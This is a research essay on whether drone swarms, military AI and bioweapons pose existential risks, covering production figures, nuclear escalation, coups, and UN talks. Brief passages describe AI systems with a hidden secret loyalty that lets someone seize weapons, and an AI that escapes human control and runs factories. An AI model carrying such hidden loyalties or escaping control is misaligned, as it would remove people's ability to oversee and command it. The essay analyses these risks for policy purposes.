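Maas and colleagues judged that drone swarms were unlikely to kill a million people, their threshold for a global catastrophe, in the near future. They doubted that a terrorist group could prepare an attack on that scale without being noticed. States could do more, but they already have cheaper ways to kill. The chapter cites an estimate of $4.9 million for one American B61 nuclear bomb. If such a bomb killed 100,000 people, the cost would be $49 a death, not counting the aircraft or the decades of development.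 Maas and colleagues concluded that swarms might be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, "but not dramatically so", and that some states might find swarms easier to obtain because they need no fissile material.

The expense may also deter armies from buying drones that can pick out individuals and navigate a city together. Jack Watling, an analyst at the British defence institute RUSI, doubts that they will rush to do so. He says in RUSI's *Are drone swarms the future of aerial warfare?* that such a system has many moving parts and would be very expensive.

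### The supply of drones in 2026

Maas and colleagues also doubted that anyone could obtain enough drones. They cited a 2019 forecast by Jane's, a defence-information company, that buyers worldwide would acquire just over 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. Consumer drone sales were far higher, at about five million in 2020. The researchers conceded that a catastrophic attack might become possible if the whole civilian industry switched to making weapons, or if states fearing a major war increased production.

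Ukraine and Russia have since done the second of these. Independent analysts estimate that Ukraine built about four million drones in 2025 and will build five or six million in 2026, according to TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world* (2026). President Zelensky claims that Ukraine produces 10 million a year and wants to double that to 20 million, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026).

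Russia is building on a similar scale. Its first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, says manufacturers can make more than 15,000 first-person-view (FPV) drones a day, as Világgazdaság reported in *Rémületes hírt közölt Oroszország* (2026). A pilot steers an FPV drone into its target while watching the view from its camera. At 15,000 a day, Russia could make about 5.5 million a year. Ukrainian intelligence believes Russia plans to build 7.3 million in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Russian aircraft production surges as Putin pivots to drone war* (2026).

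Both governments have reasons to exaggerate these wartime numbers, but even a tenth of them would far exceed the Jane's forecast. Jane's may have had larger and more expensive aircraft in mind, so the comparison is not quite fair. Still, it is hard to base an argument on the military drone market being small when two countries together are probably making about 12 million drones a year. Most countries make far fewer. *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's additional order from one Ukrainian company was for 1,320 FPV drones.

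The table combines an output of 12 million drones a year with Aguirre's cost of $200 per drone, including delivery. It compares his 50% success rate with an invented rate of 1%.

| Deaths | Drones at 50% success | Cost | Time to build | Drones at 1% success | Cost | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200,000 | $40 million | 6 days | 10 million | $2 billion | 10 months |
| 1 million | 2 million | $400 million | 2 months | 100 million | $20 billion | 8 years |
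| 8 billion | 16 billion | $3.2 trillion | 1,300 years | 800 billion | $160 trillion | 67,000 years |

At Aguirre's success rate, two months of drone production would be enough to kill a million people, so drone numbers alone no longer rule out a global catastrophe. Killing everyone would take more than a thousand years of production, even on the generous assumption that the last survivors are no harder to reach than anyone else.

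The war also suggests that a 50% kill rate is far too high for attacks on soldiers. If half of the four million drones that Ukraine built in 2025 had each killed one person, two million people would have died. Világgazdaság puts the whole Russian army at 1.3 million, and that army is still attacking. The real rate can't be calculated from production figures, because some drones only carry cameras and others hit vehicles, miss or sit in storage. An unprepared city would be an easier target than an army that has spent years learning to avoid drones. The rate for a surprise attack on civilians might lie anywhere between the table's two cases, which differ fiftyfold in the cost of killing a million people.

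Most of these drones also lack the range for a worldwide massacre. FPV drones fly near the front line. Ukraine makes an average of 300 long-range drones a day and plans to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). UNN's *Production of jet-powered "Shaheds" in Russia* (2026) cites a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that Russia makes about 5,800 long-range Geran attack drones a month. At these rates, the two countries together make about 180,000 long-range drones a year, or 1.5% of the 12 million. Both sides use them largely against infrastructure and military targets, and neither could send millions of small drones to another continent.

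Most of these drones also lack the autonomy on which Russell's argument depends. As long as a pilot has to steer each FPV drone into its target, a bigger attack needs more pilots. Armies have a strong reason to make drones autonomous, because an enemy can jam the radio link to a pilot, but a drone that chooses its own target doesn't need that link. Some drones may already choose their own targets. Weber notes that a United Nations report of autonomous drone attacks in Libya was never confirmed, but that the Ukrainian company Saker announced in 2023 that its drones were operating autonomously.

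Coordinating thousands of such drones is harder. Israel became the first state to use a swarm in combat in 2021, according to Kallenborn. That year, Russell said a crash programme could deploy mass swarms in less than two years. In 2026 Britain signed a deal for Ukrainian battlefield data to help develop AI drone swarms, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). The need for such a deal during a war suggests that the problem has been harder than Russell expected, though militaries may keep their best systems secret.

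Defences have improved along with the drones. UA.News reports that Russian assault groups have shrunk from dozens of soldiers to, often, only a few. Spreading out works well against a weapon that kills one or a few people at a time, though a city's residents cannot do it for long without running short of food. Ukraine's defence ministry has also certified a fast new interceptor, a drone that destroys other drones. Attackers are adapting too, and Russia now makes more jet-powered Geran drones than ordinary ones. It also builds 10,000 drones a month to wear down air defences, according to Ukrainian intelligence figures in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026).

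Maas and colleagues were probably right that drone swarms alone are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, but their argument about supply no longer supports that conclusion. The conclusion now depends on the drones' range, autonomy and delivery, and on defences against them. Engineers are working on the first three, so it needs regular checking.

### If AI runs the factories

Turchin's second condition was a delay in superintelligence. He was answering people who expected it to arrive before anyone could build a large enough swarm. Someone who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do any mental work a person can) within a few years might conclude that drones will never have time to become an existential threat.

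However, AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI system that could do every remote job could also operate robots, since remote work already includes the skills of mechanical engineers and animators. Language models can already fly drones and run robot arms. If AI can both design products and staff the factories that make them, robots could build more robots with very little human labour.

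Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, published by Forethought, divides this process into three phases: AI first directs human workers, then machines build copies of themselves without human help, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. It also discusses the case for an industrial economy that eventually doubles every week, and the limits natural resources would set.

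Increasing drone production from 12 million a year to 16 billion takes between ten and eleven doublings. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, robot production now doubles about every three years on average. At that rate, the increase would take 31 years. If output doubled every year, it would take a little over ten years, and if output doubled every week, less than eleven weeks.

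Industry cannot jump straight to doubling every week. Epoch AI expects output to stay close to its current trend until companies have built new factories. The supply of high-precision gears also limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, though that is still about thirty times current production. AI could speed up factory construction, but it could not remove the need for metal and energy.

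Self-copying factories would also make drones more like contagious diseases. Each drone would still kill only once, but the number of drones could grow exponentially as the factories multiplied. An attacker who could keep producing drones for years could also keep searching for survivors. Maas and colleagues doubt that insect-sized drones could do much more than reconnaissance, because they have so little room for batteries, computing or weapons. Atomically precise manufacturing might change that, if it ever works.

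The same factories could build interceptors and shelters just as quickly, so the outcome would depend heavily on who controlled the factories and who had a head start. Davidson and MacAskill ask whether one leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. A government in that position could defeat its rivals without killing everyone, so the existential danger would be permanent rule rather than extinction. An AI system that had escaped human control and was running the factories might have a reason to kill everyone, but drones would be only one of the weapons it could build.

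## Can drones raise existential risk indirectly?

Drones would be an existential risk factor if they made a nuclear war or a permanent seizure of power more likely. Some people who want to restrict autonomous weapons also argue that governments that cannot agree on rules for these weapons will struggle to agree on rules for more advanced AI.

### From a drone attack to a nuclear war

A drone attack could lead to nuclear war. A government might use drones for an attack that it would not have risked with its own soldiers, and the victim might retaliate, perhaps against the wrong country. The two sides could then escalate until one of them used a nuclear weapon.

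In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre gives several reasons to expect more first attacks. An assassin with an autonomous drone needs less skill, is less likely to be caught and does not have to kill anyone in person. (The First World War began after a single assassination.) Governments that already carry out drone strikes abroad might do so more often, and other countries could copy them. The major powers owe their military lead to decades of spending on equipment and training, and a rival might erase part of that lead by writing better software.

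Aguirre worries most about fighting between autonomous weapons. A commander wants to know how their own drones will behave, but an enemy who can predict their behavior will exploit it. Each army therefore has a reason to make its weapons less predictable and faster. A border skirmish could then escalate before either government knew about it, and an army that paused for human approval would be at a disadvantage.

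Maas and colleagues distinguish intentional escalation, in which a state strikes because it expects to gain, from three unintended types. Escalation is inadvertent when a state acts on wrong information, catalytic when a third party provokes two others into fighting, and accidental when weapons go off without a proper decision to use them. Drones could contribute to all of these. For example, a third party could use an unmarked drone to hit a radar station and start a war between two rivals.

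The war in Ukraine is some evidence that drone attacks do not easily escalate to nuclear war. Ukraine has attacked Russia with long-range drones for years, and in June 2025 its drones damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Russia knew who was attacking it, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the war is weak evidence about fast or anonymous attacks between two nuclear powers.

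### Soldiers saved and wars started

Supporters of autonomous weapons point out that machines can take the place of soldiers who would otherwise die. Aguirre compares this benefit with the cost of a slightly higher risk of nuclear war. Suppose that a war between human armies kills N soldiers and has a probability p of turning into a nuclear war that kills M people. If machines do the fighting, no soldiers die in the conventional war, but the probability of a nuclear war changes to q. The expected number of deaths is N + pM with soldiers and qM with machines, so the machines cost more lives whenever

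q − p > N ÷ M.

Aguirre estimates that autonomy would save at most tens of thousands of soldiers (N) and that a nuclear war would kill between one and seven billion people (M). If N is 50,000 and M is one billion, a rise of 0.005 percentage points in the probability of nuclear war, such as from 1% to 1.005%, would cancel the whole gain.

His ceiling for N looks too low, since most outside estimates put military deaths in Ukraine in the hundreds of thousands. His range for M may be too high. According to Maas and colleagues, the American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the countries it targeted. Estimates in the billions depend on soot from burning cities blocking sunlight and causing harvests to fail, and scientists still disagree about how severe the resulting famine would be. Still, if autonomy saved 500,000 soldiers and a nuclear war killed 285 million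 people, a rise of less than 0.2 percentage points in the probability of nuclear war would cancel the gain.

Kyle Bogosian, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as kbog, made the opposing case in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* and *On AI Weapons*. He is almost certainly also the sceptic in a long exchange beneath Aguirre's essay, who mentions having written earlier posts on the subject. The sceptic calculates that, with about 87,000 people a year dying in wars involving states, automation would save about 650,000 lives in thirty years if it prevented a quarter of those deaths.

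That is a much larger benefit, but it barely changes the result. Bogosian's own rough averages are a 10% probability of nuclear war and four billion deaths if it happens, which comes to 400 million expected deaths. Raising the probability to 10.02% would cancel the 650,000 lives saved. He accepted during the exchange that the risk of nuclear escalation matters much more than some of the weapons' direct effects.

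His better objection is that autonomy might make nuclear war less likely. Countries might fight more often if they had fewer soldiers at risk, but a clash that destroyed only machines would give them less reason to retaliate. As an invented example, suppose that nuclear powers would otherwise have ten armed clashes in thirty years, each with a 1 in 500 chance of going nuclear, for a total risk of about 2%. If autonomous weapons raised the number of clashes to fifteen but halved the danger of each one, the total would fall to about 1.5%. So a lower threshold for fighting does not by itself show that the expected harm goes up.

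Bogosian also doubts that precise weapons make governments more willing to go to war, since governments mostly fight over national interests. Aguirre replies that precision is not his main concern. He thinks governments will use autonomous weapons more freely because these weapons are cheap, are hard to trace and put none of their own people in danger. He cites the American drone programme as a case where low risk led to more violence, though he grants that it has not so far led to war.

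Bogosian sees a contradiction in claiming that the same weapons feel safe to use and are likely to cause a dangerous escalation. He adds that a victim who does not know who attacked cannot retaliate at once. But an attack can feel safe to the government that orders it and look like the start of a war to the government it hits, and the victim of an anonymous attack might guess wrongly instead of waiting. Any estimate of how often governments would make these mistakes is a guess. Bogosian notes that people have a poor record of predicting the effects of new military technology, and Aguirre agrees, though he takes this as a reason for caution.

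The sum therefore shows that a small change in nuclear risk would outweigh the soldiers' lives, but not whether drones would raise or lower that risk. A nuclear war would also not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. Maas and colleagues cite analyses in which humanity survives even a war that kills more than 99.99% of people, and others in which the survivors slowly die out or rebuild a much worse society. If one nuclear war in a hundred ended in extinction or permanent collapse (again an invented figure), a rise of 0.005 percentage points in the probability of war would add one in two million to existential risk. How much that matters depends mostly on how long one expects humanity's future to be.

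### Military AI and nuclear weapons

Drones are only one part of military AI, and other parts are closer to the decision to launch. Maas and colleagues thought that AI was much more likely to contribute to a global catastrophe through nuclear weapons than through drone swarms. They described six possible links:

1. A state could let an AI system authorise a launch or choose the targets. The Soviet Union built something close to this, called Perimeter. Once switched on in a crisis, it could launch the country's missiles semi-automatically if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, although a few human operators remained in the system.
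2. AI could speed up a conflict and leave leaders less time to check a warning. Leaders might also rush because they overestimated a rival's AI, so the rival would not even have to use it.
3. AI could fail in systems on which nuclear forces depend, such as electricity grids, intelligence computers or the vehicles that carry warheads.
4. AI-made disinformation could leave leaders and the public unsure what was happening in a crisis. A third country could use this to push two others into a war.
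5. Attackers could use AI to break into nuclear command systems. They might also break into a conventional system that shares equipment with the nuclear one, and the victim might take this for the start of a nuclear attack.
6. Other uses of military AI could make a state fear for its ability to retaliate. Cheap naval drones, for instance, might learn to track the submarines that carry its missiles. A state that expected to lose those submarines would have a reason to fire first.

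Most of these links would exist without armed drones. Drones matter most to the sixth link, even if they are unarmed. A surveillance drone waiting near a missile base could look to the defender like preparation for a first strike. A ban on small drones that hunt people would not address this risk, or the risk from AI in early-warning systems.

Maas and colleagues call the links hypothetical, but parts of them have already occurred. Perimeter was a real system, and carefully designed systems produced false alarms and other close calls during the Cold War. Adding automatic safeguards can make such systems harder to understand and encourage operators to trust a machine when it is wrong. No one has observed the whole chain from military AI to a nuclear launch, so no one can calculate how often it would happen. The first link may also be the least likely, because few states have shown interest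 in automating a launch, and senior American defence officials have said that a human will always take part in the decision.

Governments are less willing to promise this at the United Nations. In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 118 countries voted for the resolution, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. The opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, six of the nine countries that have, or probably have, nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the resolution as the Assembly's first attempt to deal with the dangers of AI in nuclear command. Many experts, including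 former military officials, had warned that false or corrupted data could "poison" such systems and lead to a hasty launch.

### Soldiers who can refuse

Drones could also raise existential risk without a war between states. A president who loses an election can order the army to close parliament, but the order works only if enough soldiers obey it. In August 1991 elite Soviet units declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days.

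Leaders of a coup have always needed many people to cooperate, and some of those people refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that robotic forces could remove this check. A drone force would obey whoever controlled its software. The three also warn that someone could build AI systems with a secret loyalty, and a lawful government might then discover only during the coup that someone else controlled its weapons.

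A coup would require far fewer drones than the massacres of millions discussed earlier, because its leaders would only have to occupy some buildings, arrest some people and frighten the rest. The threat could therefore become serious long before drones could kill a million people. It depends less on the number of drones than on how much of an army's work still requires people who can refuse orders, including the technicians who repair, arm and recharge the machines.

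Weapons could be designed to refuse illegal orders, but Aguirre points out a dilemma. A weapon that always obeys removes an old barrier to atrocities, but one that can disobey might also reject a lawful order to stop. People who worry about misalignment especially want to avoid armed machines that ignore their commanders. Letting a weapon decline to fire but never choose a new target would partly resolve the dilemma. Governments could also require officials from separate institutions to approve any domestic use of drones. Either rule would protect against a coup only if the coup's leaders could not change the software first.

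To achieve lock-in after a successful coup, the new regime would have to survive public anger, the death of its leader and competition from other countries. It would also have to control the whole world, or enough of it to ruin humanity's prospects permanently. Drones would help most with public anger. Dictators have often fallen after their police or soldiers refused to fire on crowds, and drones would remove that risk. One reply to Aguirre suggests that this could be among the most troubling effects of autonomous weapons, because an autocracy would no longer need popular support to be stable. Nonlethal weapons could have the same effect, since Aguirre notes that very effective ones might make it cheap to subdue a population.

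Drones would be less useful against the other obstacles. They cannot stop a dictator from ageing, though AI systems that kept applying the dictator's policies might make succession matter less. Drones alone also could not overcome rival states that had them too, unless one country's robot factories had already outgrown everybody else's. The same reply to Aguirre adds that people who fear permanent totalitarianism might do better to work on surveillance or global governance.

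The history of failed coups supports the claim that soldiers' refusal matters, but the later steps of the argument are conjecture because no country has an army that could fight without soldiers. Armies have not yet widely used even drones that choose their own targets, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Maas and colleagues listed mass repression and genocide among the uses of autonomous weapons that researchers had hardly explored.

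### Practice for governing AI

Aguirre's first reason to care about autonomous weapons is political. He expects that governments that distrust each other will need to agree on advanced AI, and he doubts that they could do so quickly without practice. Autonomous weapons raise many of the same problems as advanced AI, including secrecy, military rivalry and machines that behave in ways their makers did not predict. In both cases, he thinks the danger comes at first from the systems' incompetence and later from their competence.

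The rivalry has the form of a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by building the weapons whatever the other does, although both would be safer if neither did. A reader pointed out to Aguirre that understanding this isn't enough to escape it, and Aguirre agreed. Each country also needs a way to check that the other is keeping its promise not to build the weapons.

In 2020, Aguirre thought autonomous weapons offered military powers their easiest chance of reaching an agreement. Most AI researchers opposed an arms race. In one survey, paid for by a group campaigning for a ban, 61% of people opposed the weapons and 22% supported them. Few companies were making money from them. Aguirre would have exempted some autonomous weapons from a ban, including most missile defences. He wanted governments to begin with small drones that hunt people, because he thought these were easy to abuse and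 gave the major powers little military advantage.

Bogosian doubted that this would be good practice. He argued that if the world will have to develop advanced AI safely instead of banning it, armies should practise building safe autonomous systems, and a complete ban would stop them from doing so. Aguirre replied that defensive and non-lethal systems would still provide plenty of practice. Bogosian also asked what anyone had learned about governing AI from the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines. Aguirre thought the Biological Weapons Convention was a better comparison and had taught governments something about controlling a dangerous technology.

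Aguirre and Bogosian also disagreed about timing. Bogosian granted that AI weapons looked like a relatively easy subject for military agreement in 2020, but expected this to change as the weapons became more useful in battle. He was right. Russia and Ukraine now build small drones by the million, and a government that fears invasion has much more to lose from a ban than when Aguirre wrote.

### The talks in Geneva and New York

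Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2026 they came closer to an agreement on autonomous weapons than before. According to the chair of their expert group (United Nations, 2026), the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September after three years of work. It had settled the elements of a possible agreement but not whether the agreement should be binding.

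Support for negotiations had been growing. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2025). By August 2026, the number was over 70 (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the convention's review conference in November open formal negotiations.

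The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026 without doing so. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that its members gave the expert group two more years to develop an agreement and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), about 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Diplomats said Russian objections over procedure had earlier forced some formal sessions to be cancelled.

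The General Assembly has no such veto, but its resolutions are not binding. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and a second a year later by 166 to 3, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). The second led only to informal consultations, because a few countries, notably the United States, strongly opposed a mandate for treaty talks. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 to 6. In October 2026, 163 countries in the Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus cast the five votes against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

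Four of those five countries have, or probably have, nuclear weapons. The willing majority could write a treaty without them, outside the convention, and InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for this. Such a treaty might save civilians by making the weapons it covers shameful to use or harder to buy. It would do much less to prevent a nuclear war, because most of the countries that could start one would not have joined.

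Verification would be difficult even if they joined. A software update could let a drone attack without waiting for human approval, and the drone would look the same from outside. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information often does not show how much humans were involved in a particular attack. Inspectors would face a similar problem with advanced AI, so finding a method that works for drones could be useful practice even if the treaty itself did little.

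If autonomous weapons are easier to agree on than advanced AI, more than a decade of talks without a binding rule is a bad sign for agreements on advanced AI. Governments might still hold back on advanced AI out of self-interest if they came to believe that it could escape their control. Nobody has shown that agreement on one technology makes agreement on another more likely, and the precedent argument has less evidence behind it than the arguments about war and coups.

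### What donors could fund

Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises philanthropists, accepts much of the argument about war but is sceptical about a treaty. Its *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier" that could make great-power war, nuclear war and accidents with advanced AI more likely. It judges the problem neglected despite the publicity about killer robots, because the largest campaigns focus on humanitarian harm and few people study how faster decisions, complicated systems or too much trust in machines could start a war between major powers.

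Founders Pledge advises donors to fund research on these strategic risks and work on confidence-building measures instead of a binding ban. Such measures include hotlines, advance notice of exercises and agreed rules for what to do when two countries' drones meet. Founders Pledge says these measures have a track record with militarily useful technology. It would start with the countries most likely to build the weapons, possibly in talks between two of them, and put less emphasis on including every country.

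The vote in October and the conference in November both fit this judgement. Supporters of a ban have a large majority, but it does not include the main military powers, which can accept a hotline without giving up any weapons. A hotline would be little help in a clash that lasted seconds, though, and it would not stop a president from using drones against parliament. Aguirre believes that the dangers he describes require an international agreement and that lesser measures are unlikely to reduce them much.

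By the arithmetic used earlier, a $10 million programme that cut the probability of a billion-death nuclear war by 0.005 percentage points would save an expected 50,000 lives at $200 each, which would be excellent value. But nobody can measure such a small change in the probability of an event that has never happened, so a donor has to judge whether the programme would work at all by how well similar measures have worked in past crises.

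## Why are deliberate pandemics ranked above other weapons?

How many people an attacker can kill with drones depends on how many drones they can build and deliver. A contagious disease has no such limit, because each infected person can pass it on without further help from the attacker. This is the main reason longtermists rank deliberate pandemics above other weapons. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* argues that the worst biological disasters deserve extra attention because they could endanger civilisation, and that work to prevent them gets only a small share of health-security funding.

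### A weapon that copies itself

A thousandfold increase in effort multiplies the deaths from drone attacks by about a thousand, but with a disease it mostly makes the same epidemic happen sooner. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to two, then four, and by the 33rd doubling the number would exceed the world's eight billion people. An attacker who started with 1,000 cases instead of one would skip only about ten of those doublings.

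Epidemics also end on their own, because as people recover or die, each new case meets fewer people who can still catch the disease. In the standard model, if each early case infects two others, the disease infects about 80% of the population, which would leave 1.6 billion people uninfected. If each early case infected five others, fewer than 1% would escape, but that is still about 56 million people. The model probably exaggerates the spread, because it assumes that people mix at random and never change their behaviour. Contagion therefore means an attacker doesn't need enough of the agent to infect every victim directly, but it does not by itself lead to extinction.

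Some biological weapons are not contagious. Anthrax, which killed five people in the American letter attacks of 2001, does not normally pass from person to person. An attacker using it would face much the same supply problem as one using drones. The high ranking of bioterrorism therefore depends on contagious diseases, which have played little part in terrorist attacks so far.

### Four weapons compared

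| Weapon | Cost | Spread | Control by the user | Survivors in a very bad case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Mostly expertise; barely rises with the death toll | From person to person | Almost none after release | Possibly very few |
| Drones | Rises roughly in step with the death toll | None | High, since the user can choose victims | Everyone out of reach |
| Nuclear weapons | Billions of dollars to develop, then millions for each warhead | Fallout and smoke drift across borders | High until launch, then none over the smoke | Probably many millions |
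| Cyberattack | Mostly expertise | From computer to computer | Partial | Nearly everyone |

Malicious software copies itself as pathogens do, so self-replication alone does not make a weapon an existential threat. A pathogen multiplies inside the people it kills, while a computer worm can kill people only by disrupting machines they depend on, such as those in a hospital or power station.

People who argue that biological weapons are cheap often cite a 1969 estimate by experts advising the United Nations. They estimated that causing civilian casualties over one square kilometre would cost $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons, $600 with nerve gas and $1 with biological weapons. The estimate was for large military attacks by a country that already had the weapons. It is a poor guide to what a terrorist would have to spend, or to the effects of a contagious disease, which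 would spread beyond the target.

In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin compared eight military technologies that AI might improve, using nine questions about how soon each could arrive, what could stop it and how much harm it could do. One question was whether the technology could be more destructive than a nuclear war. Martin thought bioweapons could be, and that they might even cause an existential catastrophe directly. Cyberattacks probably could not be, in Martin's view, unless the world became very heavily automated or the attackers broke into automated military command systems. Drones might be, but only in huge numbers, which Martin thought unlikely.

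The other five technologies were faster weapons research, automated strategic command, better nuclear arms, nanoweapons and orbital weapons. Martin thought the last two could be far worse than nuclear war but expected them to take decades. Martin expected bioweapons and cyberattacks soonest and, of the two, rated only bioweapons as highly destructive. These judgements are one researcher's first impressions. Martin was also very worried about automated strategic command, which would add little destructive power itself but could start a nuclear war by mistake.

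Attackers cannot control a pandemic, which makes them less likely to start one but makes it more dangerous if they do. A general who wants territory has no use for a disease that will reach his own soldiers, and a terrorist who wants a political concession usually wants someone left to grant it. A deliberate pandemic is therefore much less likely than a drone attack, but if someone did release one, no side could be sure of surviving.

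### From release to extinction

For a biological attack to cause extinction, someone must want to carry it out and be able to. The disease must then spread worldwide despite quarantines and medicine, and kill almost everyone, and the survivors must fail to recover. The chance of extinction is the product of these five probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps, so if any one of them is very small, the chance of extinction is too.

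Terrorists, states and laboratory accidents each face a different obstacle to causing a pandemic that ends humanity. A few terrorists have wanted to kill everyone but lacked the skill. Whether AI now supplies that skill is disputed, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that no AI-enabled attack on the feared scale has happened. States have the skill but little reason to want their own populations dead. An accident requires no bad motive, but it does require a laboratory that already holds a dangerous enough pathogen, and few scientists would have a reason to make one that could end humanity.

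These categories can combine. A government might develop a weapon it never meant to use, and then lose control of it through a leak, a theft or a war.

Past epidemics suggest how hard the last two steps are. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, report that the Black Death killed over a quarter of Europe's people. After Europeans brought new diseases to North America, the Western Abenaki lost 98% of their population. If 98% of people died today, 160 million would remain, about as many as were alive between two and three thousand years ago. The survivors would be scattered and grieving, with a broken economy, but there would be far more of them than the biological minimum needed for the species to survive. The Abenaki are an imperfect guide, because several diseases arrived at once and colonists were taking their land.

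Disease has wiped out whole species, mostly amphibians but also a rat on Christmas Island. A species confined to one small island is much easier to eliminate than humans, who live on every continent. *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated* makes this objection to the priority that effective altruists give to pandemics. It accepts longtermism and agrees that a pandemic could be a global catastrophe, but doubts that it would reach everyone who was isolated at the time. If that is right, a longtermist should move some money from pandemics to AI.

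Millett and Snyder-Beattie agree that nature is unlikely to produce an extinction-level disease. A pathogen that kills its hosts quickly often spreads less well, so evolution tends to select against the worst combination of traits. They worry that people could deliberately combine traits that now occur only in separate diseases. No one has shown that this is possible to the degree extinction would require.

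### Who would want everyone dead?

Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is an argument that someone would eventually attempt such an attack and succeed. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white or grey, but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As quoted in *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom*, the hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments have limited ability to prevent crimes, there is no effective global government, and people have very different motives.

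The varied motives matter because of a group that Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves (quoted in *Civilizational vulnerabilities*). In an essay quoted by Mind Matters (2021), Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe suggest that these people might act from hatred, nihilism, revenge or delusion, or as part of an extortion plot. The two conclude that if killing on a massive scale ever became easy enough, someone in this group would almost certainly do it.

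Suppose that one person in a million would release a biological weapon to kill everyone if they could. Martin cites an estimate that about 30,000 people have access to the laboratory equipment needed to make a biological weapon. If they all had the skill, there would be a 3% chance that at least one of them would release it. With three million capable people, the chance would be 95%. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that people who want to kill everyone are as likely as anyone else to finish a long scientific training, when they are probably less likely to finish and more likely to get caught. But it shows why Bostrom worries more about the technology becoming easy to use than about people becoming more malicious.

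Bostrom uses "devastation" to mean something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of the world economy that lasts more than a decade. That is far short of extinction, so the hypothesis could be true even if no pandemic ever became an existential catastrophe.

Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making mass destruction easier for small groups, and warns against relying too much on governance. Longtermists have their own reason to take the second point seriously, since the remedies Bostrom discusses include much stronger global government and surveillance of nearly everyone, which a future dictator could use to achieve lock-in.

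The philosopher Émile Torres has studied who might be "omnicidal". Some are apocalyptic believers who expect a better world to follow mass death. Others are radical environmentalists who think nature would be better off without humans, or people who believe ending all suffering justifies ending all life. Torres also includes people with private grudges, such as school shooters, who might kill everyone if they had the means.

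Not all of these people want extinction. Apocalyptic believers often expect their own group to survive, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe R.I.S.E., a group that wanted to protect nature by killing most, but not all, of humanity. Someone who wants some people to survive has a reason to avoid a weapon that might kill everyone.

The most important real case is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie say sought biological weapons expressly to cause human extinction. It had money, trained scientists and several years, but its biological attacks are not known to have killed anybody. It then turned to nerve gas, and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Aum shows that an organised group can want human extinction, but its failure is good evidence that intent and a large budget were nowhere near enough to cause it in the 1990s.

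### The record of states and terrorists

Terrorists and criminals have killed very few people with biological weapons. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone. A separate list of 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015 includes one death. Many of the incidents were threats or hoaxes.

States have done much more. At least eleven had biological weapons programmes during the twentieth century, and there were 18 cases of use or possible use between 1915 and 2000. Japanese attacks on Chinese towns caused an average of 330 casualties each, but one led to a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. Most of the 18 cases came before the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and bans these weapons.

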